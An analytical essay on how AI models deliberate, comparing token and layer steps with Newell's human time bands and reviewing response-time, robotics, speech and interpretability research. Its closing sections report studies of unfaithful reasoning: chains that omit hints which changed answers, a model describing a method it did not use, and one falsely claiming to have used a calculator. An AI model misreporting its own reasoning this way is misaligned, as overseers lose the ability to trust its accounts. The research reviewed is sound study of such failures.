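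Within System 3, they distinguish communication from changes in the symbols that people communicate with. They compare this to a neural network, which can use what it has learned quickly but takes longer to learn. Their hypothesis, "collective predictive coding", treats the shared symbols as part of a statistical model of the world:

p(w, z, o) = p(w) × ∏ₖ p(zₖ | w) p(oₖ | zₖ)

Here w stands for the shared symbols, zₖ for how member k represents the situation, and oₖ for what that member observes. The product runs over all members. Shared symbols influence how each member represents the situation, and a group can predict the world better by changing its symbols, even if no member plans the change.

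By this account, agent teams speed up communication but not necessarily the rest of System 3. A team repairing the billing program could start calling the fault "the month-end bug" after a single message. But the models' weights stay fixed, so the name would last beyond the episode as a convention only if the harness saved it and agents read it later.

Sumers et al. and Taniguchi et al. both discuss Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment with 25 agents in a small virtual town. Each agent kept a list of events and retrieved the most recent, important and relevant ones. From these it drew conclusions about itself, such as that it now liked skiing. It planned its day and adjusted the plan in response to what it observed. The experiment shows that separate agent loops can support social interaction, but it imitated people's daily lives and did not test how fast a society of agents could work.

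The town also doesn't meet Newell's condition for treating a group as a unit, because each resident had its own memories and plans. The dozens of copies of Claude that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean come closer to meeting it, because they shared a goal and built on one another's theorems.

### The thinker inside the loop

Critics of the loop view can object that a harness only calls on a thinker at a lower level. A detective may write down clues, send an assistant to check an alibi and read her notes the next morning, but she does the thinking. In the repair example, the model likewise does all the proposing and evaluating.

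*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a bare language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep pursuing his goal. The comparison is meant to show what a model lacks without a harness. But it also helps critics of the whole-loop view, since Leonard can still think between memory lapses.

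The development of language models since 2023 also supports the objection. Early harnesses often used separate prompts to make a model plan and then criticise its plan. Barandiaran and Almendros note that reasoning models now often have both abilities built in.

Sumers and colleagues imagined this trend going further. A future "GPT-N" might list every possible action, simulate the results and keep its whole long-term memory in one very long text. Its successor might do all this inside the network and write nothing down. They thought either was unlikely in the near future. Still, if a model can take over evaluation from the harness, that suggests the model was doing the essential work all along.

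Defenders of the loop view can reply that the choice often depends on what the loop has stored or found out. Without the note about payment dates, the repair agent might reasonably have added 30 days. It also learned about the subscription problem only by running the tests. It deliberated over several calls by trying one repair, discovering a fault and choosing another.

A harness usually resends the whole history, so the last call contains everything needed for the final decision. The critics might object on these grounds, but the last call didn't produce that history. Similarly, when a person decides something after a week of thought, we don't say that all the deliberation happened in the final 100 ms.

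The argument from goals is harder to defend. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own goals or norms. Deliberation may not require self-generated goals, since a mechanic whose goal comes from a customer can still deliberate about how to repair the car. Newell's principle of rationality also requires only that an agent has a goal, whatever its origin.

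But saving a goal in a file doesn't ensure that it guides what the agent does. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* rates how fully modern systems implement older mechanisms on a scale from 0 to 4, and gives a stored record of an intention only 2 because nothing automatically makes the agent act on it. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, say that language models reason well over single steps but forget commitments and contradict themselves over longer tasks. They are building an agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to address this.

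The loop view is therefore most convincing for deliberation that spans several calls and depends on stored information or the results of actions. It is much less convincing as a claim that nothing smaller than the loop can deliberate. A model can compare two proofs in a single chain of thought without needing tools or saved notes, and it still has a goal set by the question, two options, and reasons for choosing between them.

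## The view that steps, not seconds, are the measure

Suppose a language model compares two proofs in a chain of thought and prefers the shorter one. The chain takes four minutes on one machine and ten seconds on another. If the text is the same both times, the model has considered the same options and given the same reasons, so on the step view it has done the same amount of thinking. Thinking is measured on this view by the number of steps and how each one builds on those before it, since the time they take depends on the machine.

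This view is compatible with the claim that a model deliberates in its tokens, its chain of thought or its agent loop. The view concerns how to compare any of these with Newell's levels.

### The argument from hardware speed

Newell's durations follow from the speed of neurons, which act in about 1 ms. If a person's neurons took 10 ms but their brain were otherwise the same, each deliberate act would take about a second and a unit task nearly two minutes. If the world slowed down to match, this person would make the same choices for the same reasons. Every level would move up one row in the table of durations, but the levels would keep their order and each would contain as many steps as before.

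Speeding up a person's thinking is only a thought experiment, but companies change the speed of language models all the time. A model's weights determine what it computes from a given text, and the chip determines how soon the result arrives. When a provider moves Kimi K2.6 from ordinary hardware to Cerebras's chips, a 10,000-token chain of thought shifts from Newell's rational band to his cognitive band by clock time. It would be strange to conclude from the change in hardware that the model had stopped reasoning and was merely reacting.

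The argument applies only when both machines compute the same function. Taalas's chip compresses the model's weights, which changes the model and makes its answers worse, so the chip differs in more than speed. Speed can also affect the text under a time limit, because a slow machine that has to stop after a minute will produce a shorter chain.

Supporters of this view also have to decide which steps to count. Kernel launches are a poor choice, since engineers can merge thousands of them into one without changing the text the model produces. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a forum post, discusses three units that Joe Carlsmith proposed in a report on scheming AIs: forward passes, tokens and the steps of a simulated environment. None of them has a fixed length in calendar time, since training can pause and users can take as long as they like to reply. Tokens and layers seem the best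 units for a comparison with Newell's bands, because each token depends on the tokens before it and each layer depends on the layer below, whatever the hardware.

### A chain of thought at human speed

If we count steps, we can ask how long a chain of thought would take at the speed of a human brain. The table below estimates this for a chain of 10,000 tokens from a model with 60 layers, which takes 600,000 layer steps in sequence. The estimates use Newell's figures and the possible matches between layers and brain processes discussed earlier. They are not a published result.

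| What we match | Number of steps | Human time per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20% of tokens with the most uncertainty, as deliberate acts | 2,000 | 100 ms | 3 minutes |
| Each layer, as a neuron step | 600,000 | 1 ms | 10 minutes |
| Each token, as a deliberate act | 10,000 | 100 ms | 17 minutes |
| Each layer, as a neural-circuit step | 600,000 | 10 ms | 100 minutes |
| Each layer, as an ACT-R production | 600,000 | 50 ms | 8 hours |

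The totals differ by a factor of 150, so this is a very rough conversion. Still, all five fall within Newell's rational band, and none of them changes when the model moves to a faster chip. (With 126 layers, the last total would be about 17 hours, which is beyond the band.)

The table's weakness is that it assumes a conversion rate between a model's steps and a person's, which nobody has measured. Researchers have, however, measured whether problems that take people longer also take models more tokens.

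### Response times and reasoning tokens

The main study is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in *PNAS* in November 2025. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, then measured people's response times to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought.

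An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covered seven tasks, including arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, and puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid turns into another and applying the same change to a new grid. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between human time and the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 generated averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about a third of their variation within tasks and 94% across tasks. The figure across tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven points, one for each task. Results were similar for five other models.

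De Varda told MIT that processing time would have been a poor measure for the models in the experiment because it depends more on the hardware than on how much work a model does on a problem.

On a single system, the choice between steps and seconds makes little difference. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose response time, when it used a chain of thought, rose almost linearly with the number of tokens it wrote. The length of the text it read had no significant effect.

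Systems that take similar amounts of time can use very different numbers of tokens. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested agents that look up financial data. With reasoning switched on, models from three companies all took between 25 and 45 seconds per question, but the median number of tokens was about 75,000 for Anthropic's models, 28,000 for OpenAI's and 9,000 for Google's. Part of the gap came from differences in how the companies report reasoning tokens, so comparing token counts between companies can be misleading too. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Token counts are most useful for comparing problems within one model, which is how de Varda and colleagues used them.

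A correlation doesn't depend on the units of either measure. If DeepSeek-R1 had written three times as many tokens for every problem, or if every person had been ten times slower, the correlation would have been the same. The study therefore supports the idea that relative numbers of steps can match when absolute times do not. For the same reason, we can't infer from it how many tokens correspond to one deliberate act.

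### Objections from other researchers

*PNAS* published three critical letters in 2026, along with replies from de Varda and colleagues. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that researchers should test the relationship by changing the length of the chain of thought. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the seven tasks, with settings ranging from no chain of thought to high reasoning effort. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six.

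They also compared 12 simple sums. People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that difficult problems in training data come with longer worked solutions. A model could then learn to write more when a problem looks difficult, even if it doesn't need the extra text to solve it.

Their accuracy result does not directly contradict the correlation. A person who adds 8 and 5 will be right whether they have two seconds or 20, but they may still take longer to add 38 and 45. If a task is easy for the model, a longer chain cannot improve its accuracy much. However, the result makes it hard to treat every token as a step that the answer required. The conversion to human time above counts every step the model took, and some of them may have been unnecessary.

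Yueqing Hu objected that the text of a chain may be "performative scaffolding", which helps the model produce its later text but does not faithfully record the computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain does not have to be faithful for its length to reflect how much work a problem takes to solve. De Varda had already told MIT that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not take place in words. Their reply seems good for the purpose of counting steps.

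Marin Dujmović used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without working in the same way. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared algorithm. They placed the match at the "rational" level, where researchers explain behaviour by what a problem requires and the resources needed to solve it. This is close to Newell's knowledge level, which leaves out internal processing, so a match there would not show whether a model's internal steps resemble deliberate acts.

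### What happens when the effort setting changes

Yueqing Hu later studied the question with Tianhong Wang, testing two sizes of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six tasks at three effort settings. They reasoned that if longer chains were just padding, changing the effort setting might disrupt the match with human times.

The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at all three effort settings. Within tasks it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the setting made almost no difference. But the setting also had little effect on the length of the reasoning chains. In arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length. They conclude that the setting works as an upper limit on length and that the model learns in training how many tokens to spend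 on each problem. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the correlation would hold if the length did change.

Their more useful evidence comes from the details of arithmetic. They compared easier and harder versions of problems in four ways, such as two numbers against three, and sums with and without carrying. Models produced more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower when they had to carry a digit in problems written with numerals, but not in problems written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern.

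Such a pattern is harder to explain by saying that models write more whenever a problem looks difficult. Psychologists have long relied on this kind of detail, as Sternberg did in his memory experiment. The carrying result is the right kind of evidence about mechanism, though much weaker than Sternberg's.

Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment on models that learned by imitating the chains of thought of other models. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators, although the imitators still wrote long chains. This counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models picked up the pattern simply by copying longer solutions to harder problems, the imitators should show it about as strongly as the originals, which learned through reinforcement learning.

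### Everyday explanations and invented words

Many of the original tasks have a formal structure, so a model might have learned which forms are difficult. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abduction, the search for the best explanation of some facts. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People had to choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. (It was the phone.)

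The 120 participants took longer over longer texts, so Arthur adjusted for the length of each problem. After that adjustment, the correlation between participants' times and token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. People and models also tended to fail at the same problems. When at least three-quarters of the models chose the wrong answer, 49% of people chose the right one, compared with 85% when at least three-quarters of the models were right.

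DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. This was lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so a weak version of the effect may not require reasoning training. More reasoning effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems, which suggests that some of the tasks Vankov and colleagues used were too easy to show a benefit.

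The correlation largely disappeared in a study of invented Italian words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used experiments in which people judged, for instance, whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to *alcolismo*, the Italian word for alcoholism. Each experiment had 60 participants and 50 items. The researchers ran two reasoning models on two experiments with two different prompts, which gave eight correlations between tokens and human times. They ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was statistically reliable. Even that one may be luck. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in three chance of at least one false positive:

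1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The models also did poorly at predicting people's answers. When both options were invented words, the reasoning models agreed with individual participants between 48% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason is that people respond to familiar fragments of words, while a model receives tokens that may not match those fragments. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps a real Italian ending, but it splits "silargloipe" into four pieces that mean little.

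This result limits the claim that the same steps take similar relative effort in both systems, but doesn't overturn it. There is no reason to expect two systems to find the same items difficult if they use different information. Choosing between "enfi" and "mavinchi" also doesn't require a series of steps that build on one another, so it is a poor test of a claim about such steps.

| Task | Models | Correlation with human time |
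|---|---|---|
| Seven reasoning tasks | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 on average within tasks |
| Six of those tasks | Two sizes of gpt-oss | 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks |
| Choosing the better explanation | Seven reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Judging invented Italian words | DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini | −0.10 to 0.28 |

### Long attempts that fail

Even when the same problems are hard for models and people, the two may spend their extra time differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues, including 4,091 human attempts at 400 grid puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer tended to take models more tokens, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

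Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer. The ratio of failed to successful length was nearly twice as high for models as for people.

One reason may be that models often keep writing when they are stuck, whereas people often stop. Among people's failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people seem to have given up early while others worked hard and still got it wrong. The models' failed chains contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful chains of similar length.

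The pattern was similar for intuitive judgements but less clear for a task about relations between objects, where each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contain just one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is mostly between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't. Running the same model many times on each puzzle would be better.

Wang's result matters for the step view because deciding when to stop is part of extended deliberation. Two systems could produce the same ranking of 400 puzzles by processing required and still use different rules for deciding whether to continue. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of dilemmas in content moderation, likewise cautions that such correlations do not establish that the algorithms people and models use are connected.

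The response-time studies are therefore good evidence that, for many reasoning problems, people and models need relatively more steps on the same items, even though their clock times are unrelated. The studies don't show that the steps are of the same kind or form the same levels.

### The world has its own clock

Opponents of the step view can point out that thinking usually has a purpose, often one with a deadline. A cup that falls from a table one metre high reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds. In that time Kimi K2.6 could write about 19 tokens at the median provider and 440 on Cerebras. It would eventually compute the same plan for catching the cup at either speed, but at the slower one it might finish after the cup had hit the floor.

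In the hardware argument, the world slows down along with the person's neurons. In reality, changing a chip doesn't change how fast objects fall. The objection is that deliberation is part of how an agent deals with its surroundings, so we can't ignore how fast those surroundings change.

Robots are the clearest case. A large model that interprets images and instructions is too slow to control every small movement of a hand, so engineers often pair it with a faster network. Figure, an American robotics company, introduced such a system, Helix, in February 2025. Its slower network, which has 7 billion weights, processes camera images and an instruction such as "put away the groceries", and updates its summary of the situation seven to nine times a second. The faster network, which has 80 million weights, combines the latest summary with new images and adjusts the robot's movements 200 times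 a second.

If the robot's hand slips, the fast network can correct the movement some 20 times before the slow network sends a new summary. In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, which adds a third network that controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots from March 2025, has a similar division. One network interprets the scene ten times a second, and another produces 120 movements a second. The system plans movements in blocks of 16. Nvidia reported that computing a block took about 64 ms. A block lasts 133 ms, so the next one can be ready before the robot runs out of movements.

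Based on the companies' figures, the table below compares these update times with the nearest row of Newell's table. Neither company based its design on Newell's bands.

| Network | Updates per second | Time per update | Nearest row for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, slower network | 7 to 9 | 110 to 140 ms | Deliberate act |
| GR00T N1, slower network | 10 | 100 ms | Deliberate act |
| GR00T N1, faster network | 120 | 8 ms | Neural circuit |
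| Helix, faster network | 200 | 5 ms | Neural circuit |
| Helix 02, balance network | 1,000 | 1 ms | Neuron |

This is a much closer match than the one for text models, whose tokens are spread over several rows. This is probably because the robots are roughly human-sized and handle the same objects as people under the same gravity, so they have about as long as a person does to respond when an object slips.

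An update of the slower network takes as long as a deliberate act, but it isn't necessarily one, because the network may be summarising a scene without choosing between operations. The network also doesn't weigh options for a minute before the robot moves. To do that, the robot would need to write a chain of thought or run a separate planner while the faster networks kept it upright.

### Speech

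Conversation also has time limits. People usually start to reply about 200 ms after the other person stops talking, which is enough time for only about two deliberate acts. They can reply this quickly because they begin preparing their reply while they are still listening.

Early voice assistants based on language models were slow because one model turned speech into text, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that this process took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Its GPT-4o model handled speech directly and answered in an average of 0.32 seconds.

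Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in the same year, listens and speaks at the same time. It processes sound in pieces of 80 ms, and its total delay is about 200 ms in practice. To keep up, it has to finish the computation for each piece before the next one arrives. If it took 90 ms per piece, it would fall 10 ms further behind each time, and after a minute of talk it would be more than seven seconds late.

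A speech model cannot write a long chain of thought before every reply, because even at 981 tokens a second, a gap of 200 ms has room for fewer than 200 tokens. To give the model more time, a developer can have it say "let me check" within that gap, as a person might, while a slower model works on the answer.

### A game in which silence is the only signal

In robots and speech, a system needs to act quickly enough, and sometimes it also needs to understand what the passing of time means. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) studied this in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* with a card game called *The Mind*. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order. They can't talk, gesture or take turns. If the last card was 20 and you hold a 24, you should probably play soon. If you hold a 70, you should wait. If your partner also waits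 a long time, their lowest card is probably high too.

The researchers had 150 people play with computer partners that followed known strategies. A simple partner waited for a time proportional to the gap between the last card and its own lowest card, for example half a second for each number in between. A more sophisticated one treated the other player's silence as evidence and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs:

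P(partner's lowest card is k, given silence until now) ∝ P(silence until now, if it is k) × P(it is k)

It played once it was at least 85% sure that it held the lower card.

Two types of AI system played the same game. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen through screenshots and clicks, played in real time through the same interface as the people. Ordinary language models played in simulated time. At each simulated second, the model received a prompt describing the state of the game and chose whether to wait or play. The game's clock stopped until the model answered, so it could take any amount of time.

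The Bayesian strategy best described how both people and the leading language models played. Some of these models were at least as successful as people. This supports the step view in one respect, since a model can reason well about waiting even when each second is just another line in a prompt.

But the results also show that steps can't fully replace seconds. The models' performance depended on how the prompt represented time, such as whether it gave the elapsed seconds or counted the previous decisions to wait. People also adjusted to their partner's pace as the game went on, and none of the AI systems did so efficiently. Yang and colleagues' comparison included agents that played in real time, so the simulated clock can't be the only reason.

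### Deadlines limit the number of steps

Supporters of the step view can accept all of this and reply that a deadline affects how well a system performs, not whether it is thinking. A chess player with three minutes for a whole game considers fewer moves than a player with two hours. If she runs out of time in the middle of a calculation, she loses, but she was still deliberating. In correspondence chess, the same calculation could take her all weekend.

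This reply also explains how clock time enters the picture:

number of steps available = time before the deadline ÷ time per step

A faster chip takes less time per step, so it can take more steps before the cup hits the floor. Speed affects the quality of the decision through the number of steps the system can complete. A system with a thousandth of a second and one with an hour are in the same position if the first takes its steps 3.6 million times faster.

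Newell might not have been fully satisfied, because he thought the real-time constraint helped to explain why the mind has the structure it has, including its fast memory. The robots' design supports him on this point, since engineers divided their control into faster and slower networks to keep up with the world.

Yet that constraint depends on how fast the parts are relative to events. If neurons were a thousand times faster, a slower kind of memory might be good enough. The structure a deadline forces on a system therefore depends on how many steps fit before the deadline. Many of the tasks people now give AI agents have no tight deadline. The team of agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean took 11 days, and the proof would have been just as valid if slower chips had stretched the work to 11 weeks.

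## Is the deciding done in the written chain or inside the passes?

Counting a model's steps doesn't show which of them determine the answer. Suppose a user asks whether the sentence "Napoleon telephoned his brother" contains an anachronism, and a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before it answers "yes". Those tokens may have produced the answer, or the answer may have formed while the network was processing the question, in which case the tokens only justify it.

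In a literal sense, a model computes everything inside forward passes, since every token of a chain comes out of one. The disagreement is about how the deciding information travels. On the pass view, it takes shape in the network's internal numbers and can stay there until the answer. On the chain view, the model has to write intermediate results down, and later passes have to read them. The two views predict different results when researchers interfere:

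| What researchers do | If passes settled the answer early | If the written chain settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the internal state before the chain starts | The final answer is already there | The answer is missing or unreliable |
| Remove the chain | The answer stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Cut the chain short | The answer stays the same | Accuracy depends on how far the chain got |
| Change a step | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the changed step |

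None of these tests is decisive alone. If a model's answer stays the same when a step is changed, the model may have computed the answer earlier, or it may have recomputed it from the question.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of a choice inside a pass comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that looked only one word ahead would have to write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme that fit.

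The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the line tended to end in "green". The change worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed too. A line about books "stacked to the ceiling" became one about shelves that were "vibrant and green".

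This resembles a deliberate act in Newell's sense, because the model uses information about sound and meaning to favour a word that then shapes the whole line. It counts against the view that nothing is decided until the software picks a token. However, both candidate words were active at the line break, so the model may have only narrowed the options there and chosen between them later.

A pass can also connect two facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it produced "Austin". When researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

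These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model also wrote the poems without a chain of thought, so they show that a pass can make such a choice, but not how often it does so when the model can reason in writing.

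### Planning in other models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models. They first trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal state. In the largest model of each family, a probe could often predict the rhyme from the state at the line break. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

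The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They ran each model on a couplet with a different rhyme, copied its internal state at the line break into the original run, and checked which rhyme came out. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and five of the model's many attention units accounted for most of the effect. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept attending to the last word of the first line.

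The patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is imprecise. The contrast between models is still clear, and it matters for every study that relies on probes, because a probe can find an answer in a part of the network even if the network never uses the answer from that part.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a simpler task. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and turning them off made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

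*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Pushing a model's internal state towards a particular rhyme or answer changed both that word and the words leading up to it. This shows that even small models can write towards a word researchers have chosen, but it is weaker evidence that they form such plans without help.

Later work suggests that a pass has something like a small workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study that the company summarised in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the internal state affects the model's present and later output, averaged over 1,000 texts. They use this average to translate an internal state into the words it makes the model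 more likely to write.

The words often appear in neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and then "done". When the researchers suppressed these unspoken words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The workspace operates mainly in the middle layers, and the next token replaces its contents near the end. On the pass view, deliberate acts could therefore plausibly happen in the workspace, though it lasts for only part of a pass.

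### Answers that exist before the chain

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose between using a tool and answering without one. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe could predict the choice with an AUC above 0.9 on two sets of problems. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random tool-use case higher than a random case without tool use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More than 80% of the early predictions matched the probe's result at the end of the chain.

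The researchers then steered the models by pushing their internal state towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but under steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume at 100 and called the tool.

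In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used four kinds of yes-or-no question to test five models without special training in reasoning. The results for Gemma 2 9B depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUC of the probe before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
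| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The chain made almost no difference where the probe could already read the answer nearly perfectly, and it helped most where the probe did worst. We would expect this if the model makes easy judgements inside the passes and works out harder ones in the chain.

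Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain with three dots, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. The models could have answered these questions without a chain, yet they often followed a wrong one. Later text may therefore be able to change an answer that forms early.

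Gemma 2 9B's results on sports are a reason not to read too much into probes. The probe predicted the answer very well before the model wrote the chain, but replacing the chain with dots changed 52% of the answers. The early state may have contained a good forecast of where the reasoning would lead, but not a decision the model could use immediately.

The steering results have a similar weakness. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote its chain, so a reversed answer shows that this internal direction affects the answer at some point, but not that the answer was already determined in the pass before the chain.

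Some errors seem to arise without the chain. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models judge sources. Whether thinking was on or off, the models scored sources with impossible statistics within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, so the chain neither caused this failure nor corrected it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The best evidence on difficulty comes from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could extract from the models' internal states with what another language model could infer from the text alone, at many points along each chain. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

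On MMLU, the probe could usually find the final answer near the start of the chain, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, predictions from the probe and from the text both started near chance and improved as the chain went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the model's internal state even in some of the harder chains.

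They also stopped the chains as soon as the probe's confidence was high. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-weight model, one of the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had near-chance accuracy at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A question that a large model settles in its first few passes may need most of a written chain in a small one. This fits Newell's distinction between preparation and deliberation well, because a large model can store more knowledge in advance.

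### Influences that the chain leaves out

If the written chain does all the deciding, whatever changed the answer should appear in it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. He added hints to the questions, such as an answer suggested by the user, and measured how often the chain acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

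The acknowledgement rate also depended on the type of hint. It was 53.9% for a user's suggestion and only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Whether researchers see a hint's influence in a model's writing also depends on where they look. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Training also makes a difference, since reasoning models mention such influences considerably more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More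 Faithful?* (2025).

A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the chain must have acted through the passes. But most of the reasoning can still happen in a chain that omits one influence, just as a student can copy the first line of a proof and derive the rest. When a chain does mention a hint, that does not prove that the mention affected the answer.

The text can also describe a different method from the one the network used. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total at about 92 and the other computing that its last digit was 5. When the model was asked how it had reached 95, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought.

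But in the same research, written chains could also misreport how the model reached its answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the work, describes a harder problem given to the model with a suggested answer to check. The chain appeared to confirm the answer, while the internal trace showed the model working backwards from it. Without a suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator when it had guessed.

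### Shorter chains and skipped thinking

If every part of a chain contributed to the decision, removing the words that seem to mark reconsideration should lower accuracy. Ding, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They made the model much less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "alternatively". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy hardly changed at any level of difficulty.

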